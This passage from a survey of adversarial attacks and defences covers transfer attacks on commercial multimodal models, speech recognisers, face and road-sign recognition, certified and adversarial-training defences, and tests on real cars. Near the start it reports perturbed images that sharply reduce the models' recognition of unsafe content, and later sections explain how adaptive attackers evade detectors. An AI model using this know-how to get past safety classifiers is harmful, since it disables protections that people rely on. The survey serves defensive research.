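The new method averaged 66.7%. Newer models are not consistently safer. The GPT-5.6 models resisted somewhat better than GPT-5.5 (69.6%), and Claude Opus 5 better than Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse than 3.5 Flash (77.6%). Results for other attacks are equally mixed. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, whereas *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 either. In Nie and colleagues' test, attack success rose from 64% without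 reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

These rates depend on a generous definition of success, since a rating of 0.5 means roughly that the two descriptions share a main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also tried counting only ratings of at least 0.9 as successes, and its own attack then succeeded in 3% to 15% of cases. This threshold may be too strict, because two accurate descriptions of the same picture can differ in detail. Success also depends on the size of the change. At 8 levels instead of 16, the success rate of Nie and colleagues' attack on six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%.

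A rough resemblance can be enough to do harm. Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures contained unsafe content such as violence. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unaltered unsafe pictures but only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

The companies do not publish enough about their image networks to show why public surrogates work so well against them. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) says that transfer is strongest between models that share a type of architecture or a training objective. The commercial models may have learned from pictures and captions, much as CLIP did.

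### Speech recognisers that shared everything but chance

For speech, by contrast, Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarial recordings did not transfer even between copies of the same model. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters. They picked 98 recordings that all nine transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make a copy transcribe them as one of eleven phrases, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 adversarial recordings. None of them made another copy output the chosen phrase, or even rank it among its ten most likely transcriptions.

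The researchers then also gave the copies the same seed, and still nothing transferred. They attribute this to the graphics processors used for training, which do not always carry out calculations in the same order. The tiny differences grow during training, so the finished networks have different decision boundaries. A second attack, which aimed for high confidence instead of a faint perturbation, produced roughly 240,000 more recordings, and none of those transferred either.

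This explains why two copies differ, but not why the difference matters so much more for speech. Image networks are also trained on graphics processors, usually from different seeds, yet attacks transfer between them. The length of the output is probably part of the reason. If each of the 13 characters in "open the door" had an independent 90% chance of transferring, the whole phrase would transfer only 25% of the time. At 70% per character, it would transfer 1% of the time.

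Abdullah and colleagues also tried the easiest possible targets, the recogniser's own lower-ranked transcriptions. If its first choice was "Mary had a little lamb" and its second was "Mary belittled a lamb", the attack aimed for the second. These attacks transferred in 6.5% of cases with faint perturbations and in 40% with stronger ones. When the attack aimed for the third choice, the rates were 3.0% and 31%.

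The large effect of stronger perturbations fits a rival explanation from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They suspected that the recordings were over-fitted, meaning that they exploited details of one particular copy of DeepSpeech. They ran the same basic attack, but added Yakura and Sakuma's method for making recordings survive playback in a room, and hid ten phrases in two-second clips of songs. Five of the phrases transferred:

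| Phrase | Clips that worked on the original model | Also on a later DeepSpeech version | Also on Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

The "Turn off the light" attack worked on a commercial service but never on the next version of the program used to create the attack, so success must depend on more than the similarity between the models.

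The test was much easier than the one from 2020, though. A clip counted as a success if the phrase appeared among the five most likely transcriptions from Microsoft, or the ten most likely from DeepSpeech. All the clips for a phrase came from a single optimisation run, so they are not independent attempts. The perturbations were also loud, as the music had only about 2.4 to 16 times their power. Chen and colleagues observed that the hidden words were stretched to nearly their normal spoken length in the clips that transferred best. Such clips may work on other recognisers because they resemble real speech. The two papers' findings are compatible if loud perturbations sometimes avoid the over-fitting that affects faint ones.

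Two earlier attacks had some success. CommanderSong, made for the Kaldi toolkit, also fooled the commercial recogniser iFlytek but not DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect it worked on iFlytek because iFlytek had adapted the same Kaldi model, while Chen and colleagues credit the random noise that CommanderSong added during optimisation. Devil's Whisper (2020) trained a small surrogate model on the responses of a commercial service. Recordings made on this surrogate alone rarely transferred, so the attack combined it with a large open-source recogniser. When Chen and colleagues reran the code, their recordings fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services for two phrases, "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house".

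### Pretraining makes speech recognisers more alike

Since then, developers have changed how they build speech recognisers. Many start with a model already trained on a huge number of recordings without transcripts, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set with transcripts. In 2022 Olivier and colleagues, including Abdullah, showed that targeted attacks can transfer between such models.

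They altered 85 recordings using two surrogates together, Wav2Vec 2.0 and a similar model called HuBERT. The optimisation ran for up to 10,000 rounds, and a third model served to select the version least likely to be over-fitted. The speech had about 1,000 times the power of the perturbation, far more than in the 2021 song clips. The researchers then tried the same recordings on twelve other models:

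| Pretraining of the target | Models | Match with the attacker's sentence | Word error rate against the true sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same kind of audiobooks as the surrogates | 6 | 50% to 81% | at least 100% |
| On other recordings | 2 | 20% and 22% | at least 100% |
| None of this kind | 4 | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The match is one minus the word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence. So a match of 50% means that about half the words were right, whereas Abdullah's team counted only exact phrases. Even so, the contrast between the groups is large, and it also held when the researchers compared versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 with the same architecture. Attacks transferred partially between the pretrained versions, but hardly at all from these to versions without pretraining.

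The last column shows how much easier untargeted attacks are. Recognisers that almost never produced the words the attacker wanted still got most of the words actually spoken wrong.

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, October 2026) tested the case in which the attacker's surrogate is the public model from which the target was fine-tuned. Organisations often download a public recogniser such as Whisper, fine-tune it for their own language or subject, and keep the result private. The attacker has only the public version and sends no queries to the target. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then altered recordings to raise the public versions' loss as far as possible, while keeping the perturbation to at most 1/500 of the speech's power.

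The fine-tuned models had an average word error rate of 16.4% on ordinary recordings and 92.6% on altered ones. The smallest effect was on a Polish version of Whisper, whose rate rose from 9.6% to 68.4%. Fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness. Abdullah and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that attacks might transfer between a model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning moves the decision boundaries only a little. The attack is untargeted, so although it can ruin a transcript, these results do not show that it could make a voice assistant carry out a chosen command.

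Standard adversarial training, which uses recordings altered against the model in its current state, lowered the error rate under attack to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues argue that this prepares the model for attackers who know its parameters, and so spends effort on perturbations that nobody outside could compute. Their own method, also called TransferBreaker, minimises

loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ₁ · loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) + λ₂ · ‖*h*(*x* + δ) − *h*₀(*x*)‖² / *d*

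where *y* is the correct transcript. Half of the perturbations δ come from the public model alone, as the attacker's would, and the other half from a mixture of both models' gradients. In the last term, *h* and *h*₀ are the internal representations in the private and the public model, each a list of *d* numbers. This term keeps the private model's representation of an altered recording close to the public model's representation of the original.

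The method lowered the error rate under attack to 27.8%. On ordinary recordings, the error rate was 18.9%, 2.5 points higher than with normal fine-tuning but lower than the 20.3% with standard adversarial training.

An attacker who knows about the defence can do better by fine-tuning a surrogate with the same method on other data. In tests on three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, such attacks raised the error rate to between 37% and 49%. These rates are still well below those of undefended models under the simpler attack, but they show that the 27.8% figure applies only to attackers who use the public model unchanged.

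### Faces

Most face recognisers have the same training objective. If this helps attacks to transfer, they should transfer well between face recognisers, and dodging attacks often do. Glasses made without any knowledge of the target worked in more than half of the *FACESEC* attempts against systems that compare vectors, and the phone-screen patches defeated a commercial camera about half the time.

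The evidence for impersonation is weaker, because master faces clearly outperformed strangers' faces only when the attacker could use the target's own recognition service. So in face recognition, as in speech recognition, attacks that cause an unspecified error transfer more easily than attacks that cause a chosen one.

*FACESEC* also contains a likely parallel to *TransferBreaker*. The glasses made with knowledge of only the architecture probably worked because the surrogate and the target shared published parameters.

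### What secrecy still protects

An organisation that fine-tunes a public model keeps only its own changes secret. An attacker who can guess the original model can download a closely related one and compute gradients on it, without sending any queries that the organisation might notice. For untargeted attacks on speech, this works almost as well as having the private model. The loss of protection against targeted attacks is smaller and less certain, though AudioHijack's success against commercial voice agents built on relatives of open models suggests that the loss can be serious.

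Training a recogniser from scratch would restore some of the protection, but the recogniser would make many more errors. Olivier and colleagues trained versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 without pretraining, and these got 9% to 11% of words wrong, compared with 2% to 3% for the pretrained ones, although better settings might have narrowed the gap. Starting from a private pretrained model may not be enough either. The companies behind the commercial multimodal models can afford to train their own, yet pictures made on small public networks still mislead those models more than half the time.

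## Defences and how they are tested

Keeping a model secret gives only partial protection, so a defence also has to hold against attackers who know how it works. Many published defences fail this test. Adversarial training has held up best, but it works mainly against the kind of change the model saw in training.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible. In 2017 Madry and colleagues proposed minimising the loss under the worst permitted change to each input instead:

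min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

Here *y* is the correct label and ε is the limit on the perturbation. The attacker's maximisation is nested inside the developer's minimisation. Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so the program approximates it. It starts from a random point within the limit and takes several steps that raise the loss, trimming any part of the perturbation that exceeds ε after each step. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered picture correctly. With seven attack steps per picture, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

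RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 per colour value, an ordinary network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0%. Madry and colleagues' network kept 44.04%. These are the leading results on three benchmarks, with the ImageNet figures from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*:

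| Benchmark | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 levels | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 levels | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Much of the progress came from more training data. The leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the number of real training photos. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, and it omits some strong results. The model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), trained on a collection of about a billion web pictures, beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. The leaderboard's best models scored just below 60% at the time, so the actual record is probably about 71%.

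Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure may be too low, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from the original training recipes even where better recipes exist. The loss may occur because a robust model cannot rely on the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

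### Robust models against glasses and stickers

These models learned to withstand faint noise over the whole picture, which glasses and stickers are not.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested how well adversarial training protects against such attacks. They trained face recognisers for ten celebrities and attacked them with the eyeglass frames from 2016, pasted into the photos. Under strong attacks, every adversarially trained model got less than 40% of the faces right. On stop signs with stickers, the best adversarially trained model stayed below 50%. The training did help against small changes to the whole image. When every colour value could change by 8 levels, one of the face models kept 73.62% accuracy, while an undefended model got nothing right.

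The alternative is to train on patches. Wu and colleagues let the attack place a rectangle over about 10% of a face or 5% of a sign. The program first slides a grey rectangle across the picture to find where it does the most harm, then optimises the colours inside it. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) compares this approach, and a newer version of it, with standard adversarial training. The arrows show accuracy before and under the strongest attack tested:

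| Training | Glasses on faces | Stickers on road signs | Patch over 5% of an ImageNet photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% → 0% | 98.7% → 24.3% | 76.6% → 0.1% |
| On small changes to every pixel | 97.3% → 36.6% | 97.5% → 42.5% | 62.4% → 12.0% |
| On patches (three methods) | 99% → 82–95% | 93–99% → 83–95% | 62% → 47–53% |

Models given standard adversarial training keep a little over a third of their accuracy against adversarial glasses and about a fifth against ImageNet patches. Models trained on rectangular patches do much better, even against glasses, which are not rectangular. On small tasks, patch training may not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports a clear gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 and German road signs with no such loss. On ImageNet, however, all three patch-trained models score about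 14 points below the ordinary model on unaltered photos.

All these tests used edited image files, which favours the attacker, who did not have to deal with printing or viewing angles. But the face models only had to tell ten people apart, and the result may not carry over to systems that compare vectors. In Cohen and Sharif's infrared tests, for example, training against patches barely reduced dodging.

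### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may still defeat it. Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing is the best-known certified defence for large networks. It makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

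A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. The vote can therefore change only gradually. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the share of copies that receive the winning label. The answer cannot change as long as the Euclidean length of the perturbation stays below

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2.33 for 99%. In the worst case, the attacker moves the input towards the side where all the copies with other labels lie. A perturbation of length *r* then reduces the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back to a share.

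Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise has σ = 0.25, and 99% of the copies come out as "stop sign". The radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58:

| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible share for "stop sign" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 63% |
| 0.58 | 50% |

In practice, *p* must be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical. Even if all 1,000 sampled copies agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share exceeds 99.3%, which limits the radius to about 0.62. This also requires running the network 1,000 times for a single picture.

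A radius of 0.58 allows only a small change. Spread evenly over a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, that change is less than half a level out of 255 per colour value. Concentrated on the 6.5% of the picture that glasses cover, it is about 1.5 levels. A pattern printed on glasses can change colours by a hundred levels or more, so the proof does not cover attacks that use such glasses. More noise can enlarge the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise.

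Wu and colleagues' measurements agree with this. When they attacked face images with perturbations of Euclidean length 3, a model smoothed with σ = 1 classified 82.98% correctly, while an undefended model managed 3.19%. When the attack used the glasses, the accuracy of smoothed models fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks, and was often close to zero. Smoothing did better on stop signs with stickers, where accuracy was slightly above 60%, higher than that of any adversarially trained model.

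Other certification methods give guarantees against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, the measure used in the benchmarks above. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, but it labels only 44.73% of unaltered photos correctly. The best model without a proof reaches 73.71% robust accuracy in tests, more than twice the proven figure.

### Why most detectors failed

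Instead of making the recogniser itself robust, a developer can add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Such detectors often work very well against existing attacks, because those attacks made no attempt to avoid them. An attacker who knows the detector can add it to the optimisation problem:

minimise loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*) + λ · max(*D*(*x* + δ) − τ, 0)

*D* is the detector's score, τ is the alarm threshold, and λ sets the weight given to avoiding an alarm. If the detector is a neural network, it has a gradient too, and the attacker can follow both gradients at once.

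An attacker may be able to evade a detector with little loss of effect on the recogniser. Near a given input, the attacker can take the direction that fools the recogniser and remove the part of it that raises the detector's score. If the two gradients have a cosine of 0.1, a step of the same length keeps 99.5% of its effect on the recogniser. Even with a cosine of 0.9, it keeps 44%. A detector is hard to evade only if nearly every direction that fools the recogniser also raises the detector's score, and in real networks the attacker has thousands of directions to choose from.

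*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts three studies that broke published defences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, using adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and at least partly defeated the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences.

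A defence obfuscates gradients if it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding every pixel to a few brightness levels does this, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. But since the rounded picture is almost identical to the original, the attacker can run the rounding step normally and compute the gradient as if that step were not there. If a defence relies on random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over them, as in expectation over transformation. Attacks made on a surrogate model do not need the defended model's gradient.

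Standard tests catch many such failures. Four defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack. But a fixed test can overestimate the robustness of some designs. One model on the list adds a step that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% once the attack was adapted to that step, which moved it from first to second. The ImageNet leader uses the same step, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so that figure may also be slightly too high.

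Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that AutoAttack can greatly overestimate a defence's robustness. The defence they studied adds a matching dummy class for every real one, so a model for ten classes has twenty outputs. The model learns to classify adversarial pictures of a cat as "dummy cat", which the system then reports as "cat". AutoAttack lowers the score for "cat" until some other output is higher. That output is usually "dummy cat", so the attack stops without causing an error. When Yu and colleagues lowered both scores together, the defence's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

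Testing a defence with adaptive attacks gives much better evidence of its security than testing it with attacks that ignore the defence. A failed adaptive attack still does not prove the defence secure, since the researchers may have missed a stronger attack.

### Checks and cleaning for signs

Patch detectors look for a small region with unusually dense detail, or one that determines the answer almost by itself, and cover it before classifying the picture again. An attacker can respond by using a smoother pattern or spreading the change over several places. The detector may also cover the wrong region, such as the number on a speed limit sign.

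Simpler methods clean the whole picture, for example by compressing it or blurring it slightly. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, August 2026) compared several of these methods on road signs with stickers, shadows or projected light. The results were erratic. JPEG compression raised one network's accuracy on German signs with stickers by 8.7 points and lowered another's by 9.0. It also lowered all four networks' accuracy on signs under adversarial shadows. Randomly resizing the picture lowered two networks' accuracy on unaltered signs by about 22 points.

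Their own method, LAMDA, changes the training instead. A vision-language model, trained on pictures together with text, describes each type of sign, for example as an "octagonal red sign". A text network turns the descriptions and names of the signs into vectors. During the classifier's training, one extra loss pulls its internal representation of a picture towards the vector for the correct sign's description, and a second trains it to learn which signs have similar names. The classifier doesn't need the language model after training, so it runs as fast as before. LAMDA improved accuracy for every network and attack tested, by 1.9 to 7.9 points for stickers. The comparison did not include adversarial training.

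The researchers also attached two printed bars to a real "speed limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres, and four networks classified each photo. The networks were right in 6 of the 16 readings with ordinary training and in 12 with LAMDA. The 16 readings are far from independent because they come from only four photos of one sign.

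The researchers tested LAMDA only against attacks computed on other models, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with ordinary gradients, and it was not trained on adversarial examples. An attacker with access to it could run the sticker attack on it directly. The study is evidence that LAMDA helps against transferred attacks, but it provides no evidence that the gain would survive a direct one.

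### Checks and cleaning for faces

Liveness checks test whether a real person is in front of the camera, and are the standard defence against presentation attacks with photos, videos and masks. They may use depth, blinking or the way skin reflects light, or require the user to turn their head. But somebody wearing adversarial glasses is a live person with a real face, and should pass. Against adversarial attacks, the check helps mainly by stopping attackers from holding up a printed or displayed picture of an altered face, which would be much easier to optimise than glasses.

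Cleaning a face picture can remove details that distinguish one person from another. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that clean only the pictures a detector has flagged, so that fewer genuine users are turned away. These systems still depend on the detector, which has the weakness described above.

Random transformations of the picture look more promising in recent tests on multimodal models, but only against a limited attacker. Malik and colleagues found that strong random transformations raised an undefended model's performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of robust models. Their attacker knew all the model's parameters but did not know that the user would transform the picture. An attacker who knew this could average over the transformations.

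### Checks and cleaning for recordings

Speech unfolds over time, which allows a check that a single image does not. The system transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two should largely agree. An adversarial recording may produce the attacker's sentence only when the recogniser processes all of it, so cutting it short can bring back the original words. An adaptive attacker can add a term to the loss that trains the shortened recording to produce the matching part of the attacker's sentence. This makes the optimisation harder, but the attacker can still compute the gradient.

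Compression can also remove a faint perturbation, unless the attacker plans for it, as Carlini and Wagner did for MP3 and Roh and colleagues did for Opus. An unexpected codec would give a system some protection for as long as the choice stayed secret.

Diffusion-based purification adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a generative model trained on clean speech to remove the noise step by step. Too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, while too much obscures the words, which the model may then reconstruct incorrectly. The loud perturbations in over-the-air attacks need more noise, so they should be harder to remove without damaging the speech. Attackers can also compute gradients through the denoising steps, though this takes a lot of memory and time.

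The most detailed recent test of detection, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, September 2025), covers speaker verification, which checks who is speaking, rather than speech recognition, which transcribes what they say. Speaker verification turns a voice into a vector and compares it with a stored one, much as face verification does with a face. The researchers produced about 630,000 adversarial recordings, most of them played through one of three loudspeakers and recorded on one of three phones, 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio.

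Earlier detectors clean a recording and check whether its similarity to the stored voice changes much. Wang and colleagues instead trained a detector only on genuine speech, to avoid tailoring it to known attacks. It learns a sphere around the features of genuine recordings and flags any recording that falls outside. They report an equal error rate of 11.2%, which means the detector misses about 11% of attacks and wrongly flags about 11% of genuine recordings. The rate for a detector of the earlier kind was 19.8%.

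The false alarm rate depended heavily on the source of the speech. The detector flagged 2.6% of genuine recordings from audiobooks but 19.9% of those from YouTube. Even at the average rate, if one login attempt in a thousand were an attack, there would be well over a hundred false alarms for every attack caught. The team did not try to attack the detector itself, so its error rate against an attacker who knows about it is unknown.

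### Which defences carry over

Adversarial training works the same way for all three recognisers because it needs only a gradient and the correct answer. The robustness it produces carries over much less well to other kinds of attack. Training on rectangles helped against both glasses and stickers, all of which strongly change a small area, while training on faint noise helped little against either. For speech, *TransferBreaker* showed that training on altered recordings can greatly reduce errors from transferred attacks, but those attacks were faint, untargeted perturbations in audio files. A model that must resist commands played in a room would presumably also need training on such commands.

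Smoothing suits tasks with few possible answers. A sign classifier chooses among a few dozen labels, and face verification only decides between a match and no match, so a majority is easy to find. A majority is harder to find in transcription, where whole sentences have to match. If each of ten words comes out the same in 90% of the noisy copies, independently of the others, the whole sentence comes out the same in only 35%. No sentence may then have a majority, in which case the formula gives no radius. Voting word by word would help, but the program first has to line up transcripts in which words are missing or added.

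Patch detectors can help protect both face and sign recognition, since adversarial glasses and stickers cover a limited area. They have no obvious counterpart for speech attacks that spread a faint perturbation over the whole recording. Liveness checks apply to face recognition and speaker verification, where a genuine user has to be present. They don't help with road signs, and they help little with an assistant that is supposed to process recordings. Comparing parts of an input over time could work for video as well as speech, because a car sees the same sign in many frames. However, an attack optimised over the car's whole approach to the sign can fool the classifier in most of those frames.

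The value of detecting an attack also depends on what the system can do next. A door can stay locked, a phone can ask for a PIN, and a voice assistant can ask the user to confirm a command. Wu and colleagues point out that even perfect detection does not determine how to act on the input, and a car that detects a tampered sign still has to decide whether to stop.

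## From laboratory models to products in use

A product contains more than a recognition model. A car combines results from many frames, and its driver can see the road. A phone applies a match threshold and checks for a live person, and a voice assistant waits for a wake phrase. An attack that fools the model may therefore fail against the product. But tests on cars have shown that the other parts can also help an attacker.

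### Four cars and thirty attacks

Most research on road signs attacks models that the researchers trained or downloaded themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested cars on sale in the US. They borrowed or rented four recent car models, each from a different leading brand. One recognises only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which makes five functions to attack.

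The team used three published methods for physical hiding attacks that had already transferred between models: the detector version of the sticker attack RP2, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The code for these methods had not been released, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They computed every attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and then put the printed stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Three methods, two surrogates and five functions give 30 combinations.

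The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which means before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. These are the numbers of drives in which each attack succeeded:

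| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Cars 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked in all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the two successful combinations used RP2, which had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers. The method with the highest transfer rate had fooled a commercial car in its own paper, but it fooled none of these four cars.

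The 6.67% and 51.6% figures differ partly because the older papers mostly average over video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues count whole drives. Both successes also came from a single function of a single car, so a different choice of four cars could easily have produced 0% or a much higher figure. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They seem too confident, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, one of which they did not test (they list five to keep the tested cars anonymous), and assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one they drove. The tests do show that an attack built on public models can reliably disable a function in a car on sale, and that the same attack usually fails on other cars.

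### What the cars keep in memory

The team then held a sign in front of each stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute, and drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking would have dropped the sign after about three seconds, but these cars delete a sign only once they have passed its position.

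With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *m* moments, and the moments are independent, then over the whole approach

hiding succeeds with probability *p*ᵐ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

| Moments | Hiding attack, 90% at each | Appearing attack, 10% at each |
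|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 22 | 10% | 90% |
| 45 | 1% | 99% |

If each drive includes ten moments, the attack that nearly always works will fail at least once in about two-thirds of drives, and the attack that rarely works will succeed at least once in about the same share.

The number of moments depends on how long the sign is in view and how long a glimpse the car needs. Wang and colleagues showed that one second is enough, but they did not test shorter glimpses. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. That gives about two moments if the car needs a full second, or about 45 if it needs a single frame from a camera that takes 20 a second. Going from two moments to 45 lowers the estimate for the same hiding attack from about 80% to 1%. The team averaged over glimpses of 0.05 to 1 second and over three common speeds to account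 for this uncertainty.

They also let the success rate vary with distance, which matters a great deal. They printed the three hiding attacks, photographed them outdoors, and classified the pictures with the models for which the attacks had been designed:

| Attack | Frames in which the sign stayed hidden | Estimated drives in which it stayed hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
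| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. A car would therefore usually detect the sign shortly before reaching it.

*Seeing isn't Believing* also includes an appearing attack. Its hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the appearing attack when counted by frames, but the appearing attack did better when counted by estimated drives, with 87.6% against 45.1%. The averages over six other models that the attacks had not been made for were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

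All these estimates assume that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. That is unrealistic, because the sticker, the light and the model stay the same, and neighbouring frames look almost identical. If each attack either worked or failed for an entire drive, the 90% hiding attack would succeed in 90% of drives and the 10% appearing attack in only 10%, however many moments there were. If the hiding attack instead failed at exactly one of the ten moments in every drive, it would never succeed. The success rates per moment are therefore compatible with success in anywhere from 0% to 90% of drives for hiding and from 10% to 100% for appearing. In the tests on real cars, the three drives for each combination always had the same outcome, which suggests that success depends more on the particular pattern and car than on chance from one moment to the next.

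Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on real cars. Their results give this only limited support, since no attack fooled Car 1, which lacks the memory, and the only car that any attack fooled was Car 2, which has it. Poor transfer from the surrogates could explain most of the failures just as well. The low test speed may also have contributed. At 5 mph the approach took about 22 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so the cars had far more chances to store the sign than they would have had in traffic.

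When an attack turns one sign into another, as the stickers on the stop sign did, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the driver sees the speed limit from the last reading before the sign; otherwise, the driver sees the one read from furthest away. Nobody has yet tested this on commercial cars. Because the car remembers what it has read, a defence against hiding attacks has to work at only one moment, while a defence against appearing attacks has to work at every moment.

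In all these tests, a successful attack caused a wrong or missing symbol on a display. An attentive driver would still see the stop sign. A car that brakes by itself when it reports a stop sign lacks this safeguard, so an appearing attack could make it stop suddenly on an open road.

### Clothing against surveillance cameras

For faces, the nearest equivalent to the car tests is clothing that its makers advertise as protection from surveillance. The Italian brand Cap_able knits adversarial patterns into its fabric, according to Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026). Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* describes a group of British designers doing something similar with shapes, colours and repeating motifs. Koebler's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (September 2026) describes watching a shirt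 by Simon Weckert in use.

A surveillance system may carry out three separate tasks: finding a person, finding a face, and identifying the face. Most of these clothing patterns can at best interfere with finding the person. A system that searches the whole picture for faces does not need to find the body, and a pattern on a shirt leaves the face uncovered. Press reports often call all three tasks "facial recognition", which makes the clothes sound more protective than they are.

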